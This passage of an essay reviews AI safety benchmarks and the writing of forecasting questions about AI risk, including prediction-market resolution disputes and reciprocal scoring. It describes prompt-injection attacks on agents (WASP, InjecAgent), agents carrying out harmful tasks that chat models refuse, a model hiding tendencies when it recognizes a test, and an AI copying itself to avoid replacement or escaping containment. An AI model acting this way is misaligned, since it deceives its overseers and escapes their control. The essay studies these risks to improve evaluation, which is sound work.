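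The two smallest categories are hard to define. To score a test, its makers need a rule for what counts as failure, and writing that rule usually means foreseeing the failure. One of the two benchmarks in the "unforeseen" category is a set of test questions that a language model wrote. Yu and colleagues put it there because it revealed behavior nobody had anticipated, such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. But they also code it as using fixed data and single exchanges, so anyone who runs it today is testing for known behavior, even if the results surprised the people who first ran it.

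The "neglected" category has a similar problem, because a risk becomes less neglected as soon as someone builds a benchmark for it. One of the five entries, *Children and the Data Cycle*, is a paper on children's rights and data ethics that contains no test of an AI model.

These problems don't overturn the main finding, and another figure from the review supports it more directly. Yu and colleagues found that 186 of the 210 benchmarks, or 89%, use fixed data. At most 24 do not, so at least 16 of the 40 benchmarks outside the "known risks" category must also use fixed data. A fixed data set may contain attacks that were new when it was published, but rerunning it cannot discover others. A count of the benchmarks that can still find new problems would therefore be even more lopsided than the split into four categories.

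### Severity and blind spots

Most benchmarks also treat all failures alike. In 166 of the 210 (79%), the main or only measure is the share of responses that pass or fail. Under this measure, insulting a user and explaining how to make a nerve agent each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of these justify their levels with evidence or an outside standard. Even a severity scale doesn't measure how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose estimating this from records of real conversations.

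Readers can allow for a benchmark's gaps if its makers disclose them. Yu and colleagues found that 72 benchmarks (34%) explicitly state which risks they leave out, and many of the others do so in part. The review's checklist for benchmark makers includes listing the excluded risks and the conditions they assumed, such as English text only, single exchanges or no use of tools. Yu and colleagues rate this as low effort, and makers already know much of what to list once they have decided what to test.

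AIR-Bench 2024 tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Its list of risks comes from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. Of the three earlier benchmarks it was compared with, the most comprehensive covered 71% of the list's detailed categories. But the paper does not identify risks that the regulations and policies might have missed.

An audit of this kind can reveal a missing test only if the risk is on its list. Neither the EU categories nor Li and colleagues' ten include people gradually becoming dependent on AI, so neither table could show that tests of it are missing. An auditor can reduce this problem by combining lists from people with different concerns, such as regulators, security engineers and the people who would be harmed.

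### Why fixed prompts dominate

Fixed prompts are much quicker to run than realistic tests of agents. Li and colleagues cite ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model imitates the tools an agent uses. An evaluation with ToolEmu takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox, but human reviewers judged that only 69% of the failures it identified were real-world risks.

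Tests that use fixed prompts are easier to repeat than tests of agents on long tasks. A developer can give the same 500 prompts to every new model and compare the results. An agent's later choices depend on what it did earlier, so two runs of the same long task can soon differ widely, and someone has to work out which of hundreds of actions caused the harm. Fixed prompts also suit academic publishing, because a data set with a single score is a clear contribution that other researchers can use to rank their models on a leaderboard.

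Realistic tests can also be dangerous, because an agent with real tools could do damage. This is a good reason to use a sandbox, but an agent may look safe in one only because it has no means of causing harm. Of Li and colleagues' 40 benchmarks, 26 give the agent only a limited set of tools, and just one, WASP, runs on live systems. WASP tests whether attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in web pages. Attackers partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases. Some of the remaining attacks failed only because the agent was not capable enough to carry them out, so more capable agents could be less safe.

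### Questionnaires and what agents do

The easiest tests to run describe a situation to a language model and ask it what it would do. TrustLLM, for example, tells the model it is babysitting and asks it to choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are poor evidence of how an agent built on the same model would behave. Hellrigel-Holderbaum has also presented the argument in a talk, *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*.

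The main example is an AI system that its company is about to replace. In a questionnaire, the model would read that it will be replaced and that it could secretly copy itself, then answer whether it would. An agent in that position would instead see colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, and a cheerful email that mentions tomorrow's update. It would have to notice the opportunity and work out its options without prompting, then act through many small steps, each of which might look harmless.

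The best evidence for the argument comes from studies that compare the same model in both settings. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite two that found models usually refuse harmful requests in conversation but often carry them out as agents. In another study, researchers gave a misaligned model standard safety training based on human feedback. The model then behaved well in conversation tests but not in agent tasks, so anyone who relied on the conversation tests would have thought the training had worked.

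Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also note that tools and planning software greatly improve models' results on mathematical puzzles and machine learning competitions. This evidence is weaker because it shows that agents can do more than chatbots, not that they behave differently from what they say. A more direct test would give many models both a questionnaire and a realistic agent task, and check whether the answers predict the behavior. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the question open, and accept that questionnaires may be valid for chatbots that cannot act.

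They also suggest checking any safety test by deliberately training models to have a known dangerous tendency and seeing whether the test detects it. A test that misses these models should not count as covering the risk. Passing this check is weaker evidence that a test covers the risk, because a model that recognizes the test might hide a tendency that the deliberately trained models show openly.

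An auditor should therefore record the format of each test as well as its topic. For example, Li and colleagues include MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text-based adventure games, among their 40 agent benchmarks, while Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young classify it as a questionnaire because the model only chooses from written options. If it were the only test of some risk, an auditor using the first classification would mark that risk as covered, and an auditor using the second would not.

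### What narrow tests are good for

Narrow tests find real faults. AgentHarm gives agents simulated tools and a fixed set of harmful tasks, such as fraud. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed about half of the tasks even when no one tried to get around its safeguards. InjecAgent hides an attacker's instructions in the material an agent reads. GPT-4 followed them 24% of the time, and 47% when the attacker worded them more forcefully. Developers can act on results like these without knowing how safe the model is overall.

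A failure is more informative than a pass because it proves that the fault exists, while a pass shows only that the test's prompts did not trigger it. Repeating the same test after an update can also show whether the update made the model worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young object mainly to broad claims about safety or ethics. They regard AgentHarm as a substantial improvement on questionnaires and recommend more tests aimed at specific threats.

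A benchmark is useful for comparing models only on the risk it tests. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed. Their measure of agreement was 0.10, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some disagreement is expected because the benchmarks cover three different risks, and refusing a criminal's request is a different skill from ignoring instructions hidden in a web page. A company whose agent reads customers' email should compare models on a benchmark that tests whether they ignore hidden instructions, even if another benchmark has "safety" in its name.

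## Turning a concern into a question that can be resolved

The title of a forecasting question can mislead people as easily as the name of a benchmark. A hurried reader sees only the title, but the resolution criteria determine the answer, and the question's writer can end up with criteria that don't match the title. McCaslin and colleagues used a template to limit this mismatch when they turned their interviewees' warning signs into questions. They wanted to keep as much of each original idea as possible while making the question easy to resolve. They also tried to avoid questions whose answers were nearly certain in advance.

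### Writing the question step by step

The writer first states the concern in one sentence, before working out how to check it. For example, one of FRI's interviewees was concerned about AI "enthralling and directing the actions of 10s of thousands of people", as a cult might. The writer should keep the original sentence and compare every later version with it.

The next step is to draft several versions of the question that measure the concern in different ways. For AI cults, a writer could survey people about how far they obey an AI system, count news reports of groups that take orders from one, or ask whether a government will hold an inquiry. McCaslin and colleagues use a template to compare versions by how much of the concern each one captures and how efficiently, how clearly it would resolve, and how much effort it demands of forecasters.

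For each version, the writer then lists cases that would wrongly count as "yes" and cases that would wrongly count as "no". FRI chose a survey for the AI cult question, which resolves "yes" if, by 2050, at least 2% of respondents in a representative US survey strongly agree both that they rely on an AI's advice for nearly every important decision and that the AI they use most knows what is best for them. A wrong "yes" could come from people who have a reliable AI doctor and financial adviser, since they might agree with both statements without belonging to anything like a cult. A real cult of 50,000 Americans would be a wrong "no", because it would include only about one in 5,000 US adults.

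A threshold of two percent of US adults is more than five million people, at least 50 times the interviewee's "tens of thousands". An ordinary survey can't reliably detect a group as small as the interviewee had in mind, so choosing a survey meant raising the threshold. A question writer who wanted to keep the original number would need a different source, such as reports on named groups.

Comparison figures help writers choose a sensible threshold. Another FRI question asks about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life. One way it can resolve "yes" is if AI systems restrict the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for at least three months. McCaslin and colleagues note beside this threshold that the US No Fly List had 81,000 people in 2016. Three percent of US residents would be about ten million, so forecasters can see how far the threshold is beyond current practice.

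The writer also has to name a source and say what happens if it is late, wrong or revised. *Mantic Monday* describes a Kalshi market on how many people watched the Oscars, which was due to resolve when a major news source published the figure. The New York Times published a preliminary number without labeling it as such, then a higher one the next day. Kalshi kept the first number. A Polymarket question on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad relied on a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a research group. Hours before the deadline, the map briefly and falsely showed the town as captured, and the market resolved "yes". The institute later said the change was unapproved. A rule requiring the map to show the capture for a full week would probably have prevented this.

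A question that depends on a survey also needs a rule for what happens if nobody runs the survey. The AI cult question has no such rule. In another question, about whether safety leaders expect AI to cause extinction, FRI avoids the problem by promising to run the survey itself.

Finally, the writer should ask someone who hasn't heard the original concern to resolve the question for a few invented cases. FRI's writers got comments from colleagues and could send a draft to the interviewee, but these readers already knew what the question was supposed to mean. A new reader would be more likely to notice that part of the AI cult question requires respondents to "strongly agree" with "Do you often feel worried", which is a question rather than a statement. The new reader can also guess the concern from the wording alone, and a wrong guess suggests that the question no longer matches it.

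### What wording cost in FRI's questions

One interviewee named several large political or social changes, including a next generation of machine learning researchers with an "alignment-friendly culture". McCaslin and colleagues turned this into a question with two conditions, both of which must be met by 2030. First, in a representative survey of machine learning researchers under 35, at least 80% must agree that safety and alignment research is important and that most of their colleagues care about making AI systems safe and aligned. Second, over some year, AI safety, AI alignment or related terms must be mentioned in sessions of Congress at least as often as "environment", "sustainability" or related terms.

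The survey measures what young researchers say about safety, and they can say it matters without giving anything up. The second condition measures what politicians talk about, so the answer would be "no" even if every young researcher put safety first, as long as Congress kept debating water pollution. A simple word count would make this condition even harder to meet, because it would also include speeches about "the business environment". The team may have brought in Congress because the interviewee also mentioned political changes, but the question's title is just "Alignment-friendly culture".

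The same interviewee also named a new generation of researchers who understand the alignment problem better and take it seriously by 2037. The question for this prompt leaves out Congress. Its criteria are either a similar survey or alignment courses at half of the top 100 US universities, plus an expert panel's view of published papers. Two very similar prompts therefore became questions that could easily have different answers.

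Another interviewee was concerned that the research agendas of 2022 would make minimal progress on the alignment problem. The resulting question also has two conditions. First, when surveyed on how much alignment research reduced the chance of unaligned transformative AI, the leaders of six organizations that existed by 2022 must give a median answer of 10% or less. Second, no paper from these organizations may have won an Outstanding Paper prize at any of three major machine learning conferences by the end of 2030.

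A single prize would make the answer "no", even if every leader thought the research had achieved nothing. The winning paper wouldn't have to be about alignment, and one of the six organizations is Anthropic, which also does other kinds of AI research. The leaders may be generous, because they would be judging work that includes their own. The survey wording is also ambiguous. A leader who thinks research cut the chance from 20% to 15% could answer 5%, the drop in percentage points, or 25%, the relative drop, and the 10% threshold lies between these answers.

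The interviewee had paired this lack of progress with a second warning sign, that people worried about extinction would have little influence on major AI projects. McCaslin and colleagues made the second sign a separate question, so neither question captures the combination.

One question left out the main subject of the concern it was based on. An interviewee named a lack of progress on AI regulation and public discussion by 2030, and suggested measuring it by the tone of New York Times coverage. The question instead requires private investment in AI to exceed $500 billion and to be growing by at least $30 billion a year. It also requires that, in the median country of an international survey, fewer than 70% of people say AI has mostly been bad for society. It could therefore resolve "yes" even if every country passed strict AI laws. The team may have reasoned that governments are unlikely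 to regulate a booming industry that the public doesn't object to.

The team ran out of time to write questions for two of the 31 alignment prompts, one on AI systems that seek power or deceive people and the other on the political response to AI risk.

### How wording changed the questions' distinctiveness

Tegan McCaslin, who matched the alignment prompts to platform questions for FRI's topic audit, also matched the finished questions and rated both for distinctiveness. Ratings ranged from 0, if a platform already had essentially the same thing, to 1, if no platform had anything like it. The mean rating was 0.67 for the prompts (McCaslin and colleagues call this "conceptual uniqueness") and 0.71 for the finished questions.

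Wording made more difference than these means suggest, since the two ratings matched in only about 40% of cases. The other questions gained and lost distinctiveness about equally often, so the changes nearly canceled out in the average. For example, a prompt about an AI that can plan and understands its strategic situation was rated 0.8, while the finished question was rated 1 because it depends on whether one named researcher is at least 90% confident that such an AI exists.

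A higher-rated question isn't necessarily better, because the ratings measure how much a question differs from those that platforms already publish. A question can therefore score higher by moving away from the concern it came from. For instance, adding Congress to a question about researchers' culture makes it less like other questions but also less faithful to the prompt. Rating each finished question against its own prompt would better test how much of the original concern was lost in the wording.

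The ratings are also rough. McCaslin and colleagues describe the exercise as highly subjective, and with only one rater, we can't tell how far another person would have agreed. The scale had just five steps, so some mismatches could reflect small shifts in the rater's judgment rather than real changes in content.

### Combining conditions with AND and OR

Writers can reduce either false alarms or misses by combining conditions. A question that joins two conditions with AND resolves "yes" only if both are met, so it produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. Joining them with OR has the opposite effect, because either condition is enough for a "yes".

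Suppose an AI company loses control of a system in 100 of 1,000 possible futures. Three warning signs, A, B and C, each appear in 80% of those 100 futures and in 20% of the other 900, independently of one another.

| Rule for "yes" | Real cases caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Share of "yes" answers that are real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| A AND B | 64 | 36 | 64% |
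| A OR B | 96 | 324 | 23% |
| At least two of A, B and C | 90 | 94 | 49% |

Requiring both A and B, instead of A alone, cuts false alarms from 180 to 36 but raises missed cases from 20 to 36. Accepting either one misses only four cases but produces 324 false alarms. Requiring two of three signs produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer cases than A alone, though someone has to write and check three conditions instead of one. FRI's question about AI systems helping to develop AI requires at least two of three signs.

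Combining signs helps less when they tend to appear together for reasons unrelated to the concern, and it changes nothing when they always appear together. For example, two conditions based on the same survey could both be wrong because the survey reached the wrong people.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest joining signals with AND when each is weak and often appears when nothing is wrong, and with OR when each is strong but misses many relevant cases. Of their ten alignment questions that combine different themes in an unusual way, eight use AND. These questions are therefore more likely to miss what the interviewees feared than to raise a false alarm. Each extra AND condition also makes a "yes" less likely and the question harder to read, so the team sometimes removed conditions, which can lose part of the original concern. For example, the interviewee behind the question about AI shutting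 people out of ordinary life had specified that the response would be inadequate, but the finished question leaves this out.

FRI's question on nuclear weapons shows the danger of joining resolution conditions with "or". The interviewee was concerned about countries using AI decision-making in their nuclear launch process. Two of the three ways to reach "yes" require an official to say that this has happened or is planned, or that an AI system caused a nuclear incident. Governments keep launch procedures secret, so these conditions could easily miss real cases. The third way instead requires AI to be a main worry among nuclear risk experts and US government spending on AI to reach at least 0.1% of GDP. Both could happen while every country kept AI out of its launch process.

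### The case for strict criteria

Supporters of strict resolution criteria want to hold forecasters accountable, which is impossible when a pundit says only that something "might happen". McCaslin and colleagues give the example of "major progress" in understanding how AI systems work. A question about such progress needs specific resolution criteria, so that nobody can later dispute whether the progress was "major".

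Strict criteria also give forecasters feedback. A forecaster who gives a clearly defined event an 80% chance will find out whether it happened. Over many questions, they will also find out whether events they put at 80% happen about 80% of the time.

Forecasts are easier to compare when everyone answers the same question. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance of "major progress", meaning a prize-winning paper, and another gives 10%, meaning a full explanation of how a large model works. They may not disagree at all, and the average of their forecasts, 40%, does not estimate the probability of either event.

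Vagueness also makes it easier for people with money at stake to dispute the outcome. *Mantic Monday* describes a Polymarket question on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. Holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on disputed Polymarket questions. In February 2025 they decided that an apparent agreement didn't count, and the agreement then collapsed. In March, traders who had bet on "yes" raised it again when few people were voting, and won.

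Disputes like this are rare. Scott Alexander points out in the same post that Polymarket resolves about 1,000 markets a month and Kalshi nearly 5,000, so a few will inevitably go wrong. But the number of disputes doesn't measure how well questions capture what people care about. FRI's question on regulation could resolve without dispute, because investment totals and survey results are easy to check, and still provide no information about regulation.

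### When precise wording settles a different question

The main objection to strict criteria is that they can produce a clear answer to something other than what people wanted to know. Two Polymarket disputes show different ways this can happen.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had vowed not to wear a suit until the war with Russia ended. A Polymarket market would resolve "yes" if he was photographed or filmed in a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025, according to the rule quoted in Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*. On June 24 he attended a NATO event in a jacket and trousers that appeared to be made of the same fabric. The BBC called it a suit, but UMA voters changed sides several times before settling on "no". 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reports that more than $160 million depended on the answer.

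The rule for the bet on whether Zelensky would wear a suit gave exact dates but, as quoted, didn't define a suit. A menswear writer told Wired that his outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people wouldn't think of it as one. Defining a suit as a matching jacket and trousers would have helped to settle the bet, but not to show whether Zelensky had given up his wartime style of dress, which was what people were curious about.

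In the Venezuelan case, the rules did define an invasion. Polymarket's contract on whether the United States would invade Venezuela in 2026 required a military offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". The news site Quartz reports that traders had bet more than $10.5 million on the question. In January 2026, US forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in a raid that killed 75 people, and Donald Trump said the United States would "run" the country. Polymarket said that the raid and Trump's statement were not enough to count as an invasion, and the price of "yes" fell below 5%.

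The ruling was a reasonable reading of the contract, though traders accused Polymarket of redefining words. The contract defined "invade" more narrowly than many people would, and the definition depended on intentions, which outsiders can't observe directly. Days after US troops had stormed the capital and taken the president, someone who saw only the title and the price would have concluded that the chance of a US invasion was less than 5%.

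A single word can cause the same trouble in other markets. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket question on peace with Iran was stuck over whether an interim deal could count as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). The law firm Steptoe describes a similar problem with Kalshi's $47.3 million market on who would perform at the Super Bowl. The rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in the halftime show, dancing and mouthing lyrics, and people disagreed about whether that counted as performing.

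These disputes were about politics and entertainment, but AI questions have the same weaknesses. Two markets used the Arena chatbot leaderboard at the same time on October 31, 2025. In Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*, the rules for the "best" model switch off style control, the adjustment for length and formatting. The rules for the "top" model, listed by the market tracker Struct, leave it on. A company whose chatbot won votes with long, neatly formatted answers could have had the "best" model but not the "top" one. Both sets of rules are clear, so there is nothing to dispute, but readers couldn't tell the difference from the titles.

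McCaslin and colleagues reproduce another AI question that could lead to a real argument, on whether an AI will "escape containment" by 2029. It resolves "yes" if an AI on one server ends up also running on another, provided nobody deliberately copied it or intended it to do this. A faulty backup program might therefore be enough for a "yes", while an AI that took control of its developer's entire network while running only on its original server would not count.

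Alexander thinks no set of rules can cover every case. The most interesting proposal he has seen is to have language models write the rules, because they can list pages of unusual cases, but he expects a model to make something up eventually. Longer rules might well have prevented the argument over the suit, but would have helped less with the Venezuelan market, where the definition was narrower than the title. They would also take longer to read, so more people would probably rely on the title alone.

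Question writers can publish the original concern next to the question and list the cases where they know the two don't match. They can also ask a second version of the question with a different definition. A market on whether US troops would fight on Venezuelan soil could have run beside the one on invasion. If the first stood at 60% and the second at 5%, readers would know that the answer depended mainly on the definition.

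## Using judges when no public fact settles the question

Some questions have no published answer, however carefully they are worded. For example, no official source reports how well researchers understand the inner workings of language models, or which AI systems can plan strategically. A question writer can ask about something measurable instead, which may change the question's meaning, or appoint judges to decide the answer. Judges can keep the question closer to the original concern, but forecasters then have to predict the judges' opinion. Outsiders can check what the judges decided, but not whether they were right.

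### Naming one expert

The easiest option is to name one person in advance as the judge. One of McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees wanted to know whether anyone would develop "advanced, planning, strategically-aware" AI, a category defined by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The finished question resolves "yes" if, by 2030, Carlsmith says he is at least 90% confident that such an AI exists. If he is unavailable, people who were researchers at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2022 will nominate a panel to decide.

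A single email to Carlsmith could settle this question, and he is well placed to apply a definition he wrote. But he could answer "no" even if the AI exists. He might be only 85% confident that it does, or he might never see the most capable systems because companies keep them internal. A forecaster who knows how cautious Carlsmith is could also outscore one who knows more about AI.

Another FRI question depends on Chris Olah, who researches interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally. One way it can resolve "yes" is if Olah believes that progress in interpretability has been "at or above the 80th percentile, relative to expectations". The question doesn't specify whose expectations, and it includes no record of them. After seeing what happened, Olah would have to remember what people had expected years earlier. The question writer could have avoided this by asking him at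 the start what 80th-percentile progress would look like.

### Convening a resolution council

A resolution council is a standing group that judges many questions. Nuño Sempere's *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a long list commissioned by Open Philanthropy, includes many questions that would resolve to such a council's best estimate. One is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. China probably won't publish the figure, and its mix of state and private business makes government spending hard to separate from private spending.

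The list also includes a question about how much extinction risk comes from the first training run at least ten times the size of GPT-4's. Sempere comments that using a council to resolve it would partly defeat the purpose, because its members wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters. By contrast, a council judging Chinese spending in 2040 could look at 16 years of budgets, chip sales and data center construction that forecasters in 2024 could not see.

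The forecasting group Parallel Forecast set up an AI Forecasting Resolution Council to serve any forecasting project. A project submits its question on a form, and the organizers reply within a week to say whether the council can take it. The organizers planned to start with at least five members with technical backgrounds in AI, drawn from different organizations. The members would meet about once a quarter and decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote. The organizers expected each batch of questions to take five to nine hours per member, or 100 to 180 hours a year for five members combined. Members would receive a symbolic payment.

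The organizers wanted the council to help when a question's literal answer would be misleading. Suppose someone predicted in 2000 that, by 2020, an AI would reach a superhuman level at the board game Othello by playing only against itself. The organizers believed that the technology existed by 2020 but that nobody had bothered to build the system. A literal "no" would therefore reflect researchers' lack of interest in Othello. A council could instead judge whether someone could have built the system by then.

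Council members did not have to give reasons for their votes, which is a serious weakness. Five AI researchers may share the same blind spot, and outsiders can't look for it without seeing their reasoning. The organizers also planned to publish past verdicts to guide later ones. This would make decisions more consistent, but it could cause the council to repeat an early mistake.

### Letting token holders vote

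Kalshi has a staff member decide whether an event meets a market's rules, which is quick but makes the company the judge of its own markets. Polymarket lets holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote on disputes. *Mantic Monday* explains that voters stake their tokens, and the losing side forfeits its stake to the winners. Voters therefore gain by choosing the side they expect to win. For example, a voter who is 70% sure that "yes" is correct but 80% sure that most of the others will vote "no" has a better chance of being paid by voting "no".

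The argument for this system is that the truth is usually the easiest answer for strangers to agree on. If someone buys a lot of tokens to force through a false verdict, other people can profit by voting for the true one. UMA holders also want people to trust the system, because their tokens would lose value if platforms stopped using it.

The system failed in the second vote on the Ukrainian minerals deal, which traders started while Polymarket's employees were out of the office. With two minutes left, an employee announced that the company favored "no". Voters almost always follow these announcements, but this time it was too late to switch. Polymarket then changed its recommendation to match the side that was winning, and the final vote was 99% for "yes". The result was therefore poor evidence that Ukraine had agreed to a deal.

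Token votes would work especially badly for questions about what happens inside AI companies. If the question were whether a company's AI had deceived its developers, most token holders would have little evidence beyond the company's own account, but they would still be paid for agreeing with each other.

### Surveying a panel in the future

A question writer can also promise to survey experts later. FRI plans a 2030 survey asking safety team leads at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the research nonprofit ARC how likely it is that training a highly capable AI with existing techniques would lead to extinction within 20 years. The question resolves "yes" if the median answer is above 50%, although the interviewee who suggested it had said 95%.

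This takes more work than emailing one expert, because someone has to keep track of the right people for years and persuade them to answer. The result can also depend on a single job change. If four leads answer 10%, 40%, 70% and 95%, the median is 55% and the question resolves "yes". If the person who said 70% had left and their replacement said 50%, the median would be 45% and it would resolve "no". The most worried leads may also be the most likely to resign before the survey.

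The choice of panel matters even more when experts disagree. One FRI question depends partly on whether "a panel of AI alignment researchers" thinks a new method has no substantial alignment problems. The question has no rule for choosing the researchers, so whoever selects them could effectively decide the answer.

Some questions about distant outcomes can be resolved sooner because they ask what another group will predict a year from now. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* warns that this adds layers of indirection and administrative work.

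### The LEAP question on AI progress

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most of its questions are about facts outsiders can check, but one describes three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI can write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompete any human software engineer. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress.

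In its first report, in November 2025, FRI said the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. Bouchard (2025) objected, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, that respondents had predicted a share of votes, not a probability. For example, a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the national vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning the election.

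Suppose a forecaster is 60% sure that progress will be rapid and expects all the panelists to agree about what happened. She thinks there is a 60% chance that every panelist will choose "rapid" and a 40% chance that none will. If she reports the most likely share of panelists, she will answer 100%, and so will someone who is 90% sure of rapid progress. LEAP scores answers by squared error, so her best answer is the probability-weighted average of 100% and 0%, which is 60%. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey.

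Even then, her answer matches her probability only because she expects the panel to be unanimous and right. Another forecaster might give rapid progress a 5% chance but expect 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. His best answer would be 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20%, or 23%. Someone who answers 23% could therefore think rapid progress is very unlikely.

Panelists judging AI in 2030 are unlikely to be unanimous, because people already disagree widely about current AI. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, told Bouchard that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived in 2025, while Bouchard thought it assumed far too much progress.

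Murphy at first defended presenting the results as probabilities, and argued that predicting the panel's choice lets FRI reward accuracy. By December 2, FRI had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard credits another critic, who writes as titotal, with persuading FRI.

The new wording describes the question accurately, but we can't tell from it which question people thought they were answering. At least one superforecaster who took part has said he misread the question. A future survey could ask for each person's own probability of rapid progress as well as the share of panelists they expect to choose it. FRI could score only the second answer, but most readers want to know the first.

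### Paying forecasters to predict each other

LEAP's respondents have to wait until 2030 to find out how the panel votes. Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by rewarding forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters say now. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends recruiting people with strong track records and dividing them into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer their prediction is. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully and answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

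This method can score questions that will never have a public answer, such as how many COVID-19 deaths a mask mandate would prevent. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger and colleagues, also recommends it for long-range scenarios. It avoids the problem that nobody could collect a reward after human extinction.

The 2021 paper first tested the method on ten questions whose answers would soon be known, on topics including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. After exclusions, 1,284 participants remained in three randomly assigned groups. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third group entered a random prize draw.

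Both groups with accuracy prizes did better than the third. The two prize groups did not differ statistically significantly on the main measure, which used each person's middle estimate (p = 0.40). On a second measure, which used the full range of estimates, the group scored on real outcomes did slightly better (p = 0.03).

This was an easier test than a question with no answer would be. The superforecasters who took the survey were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so they had a reason to be accurate. Neither team has that incentive when reciprocal scoring is used on an unanswerable question.

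In a second study in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated US COVID-19 deaths with and without each of 13 policies. They assumed that each policy would start immediately with everything else unchanged, so that they wouldn't treat a mask mandate as a sign that deaths were already high. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They expected the most effective package, a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, to prevent more than 40,000 deaths in 2020.

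Later research supported some of the forecasters' rankings, such as the low ranking for banning gatherings of more than 50 people. Evidence for stay-at-home orders was weaker, although the forecasters had ranked a three-week order as the most effective single policy. Karger and colleagues point out that the studies often defined these orders differently.

### How reciprocal scoring rewards shared error

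The COVID-19 forecasters' median estimate for 2020, without any new policy, was 280,000 deaths. The actual number was just under 379,000, so the estimate was too low by about 99,000, more than twice the number of deaths they thought the best policy package would prevent. Other forecasts at the time were similar, and the policy rankings could still be right. But a forecaster who privately expected 380,000 deaths would have earned more by reporting 280,000, because the payment depended only on the other team's forecasts.

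Karger and colleagues also model a forecaster who wants both to be accurate and to win the prize. Her best answer is a weighted average of her own estimate and what she expects others to say. Suppose she thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 50%, expects the others to say 10%, and cares three times as much about matching them as about being right. She would report (50% + 3 × 10%) / 4, or 20%.

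The paper concludes that forecasters will report their own estimates if everyone's information is right on average, because a forecaster then has no reason to expect others' estimates to differ from hers. But if everyone relies on the same misleading sources, they can agree closely and all be wrong.

Forecasters might also agree on an answer that takes little work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They could win by all saying zero without doing any research, or 100 million after a quick search. Including one person known to work hard solves this if everyone expects careful research to lead to the same number. Careful research on AI extinction often doesn't, since the experts and superforecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' study disagreed widely.

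Secret information causes a further problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only about a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it, so a forecaster who has read the article can safely use it. But if she works at an AI company and knows about an unpublished accident, the other team probably won't find out, and she would do better to ignore the accident even though it is some of the most relevant evidence anyone has.

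Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey after the COVID-19 tournament said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They said the difference averaged only 15%, but it could be larger on AI risk, where forecasters have more reason to expect the other team to disagree.

### When judges are worth using

Judges are most useful when they will have evidence that forecasters lack today. A council of judges could reasonably estimate past Chinese spending on AI, even without an official figure. Its opinion on whether AI will eventually cause extinction would be much harder to trust, because its members might know little more than the forecasters. A good Brier score on that question would mainly show that a forecaster could predict the council's opinion.

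An organizer can test judges on questions whose answers will become public later. For instance, the judges could estimate how much computing power a company used to train a model before the company discloses the figure. The organizer can also give the same question to two separate panels. If the panels disagree, the answer depends on who is judging, though agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

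Some questions are worth asking in two forms, one settled by judges and one by public facts. On AI regulation, for example, one question could be how much progress a panel thinks there has been, and another could be how many countries have passed binding AI laws. If many countries had passed laws but the panel saw little progress, its published reasons might show that the laws were weak or unenforced.

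## Scoring how much a question tells us

The answer to a question with clear criteria and good judges may still barely change anyone's view of the ultimate question. The Forecasting Research Institute checks for this using value of information (VOI), which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change their belief about another. VOI rates the question rather than the forecaster, and a question writer can calculate it before any question resolves.

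### The formula

Call the ultimate question U and the indicator C. The formula uses four probabilities:

- p, the forecaster's current probability that U will happen
- c, the probability that C will happen
- y, the probability of U if C happens
- n, the probability of U if C doesn't happen

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new belief q is from the old belief p:

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

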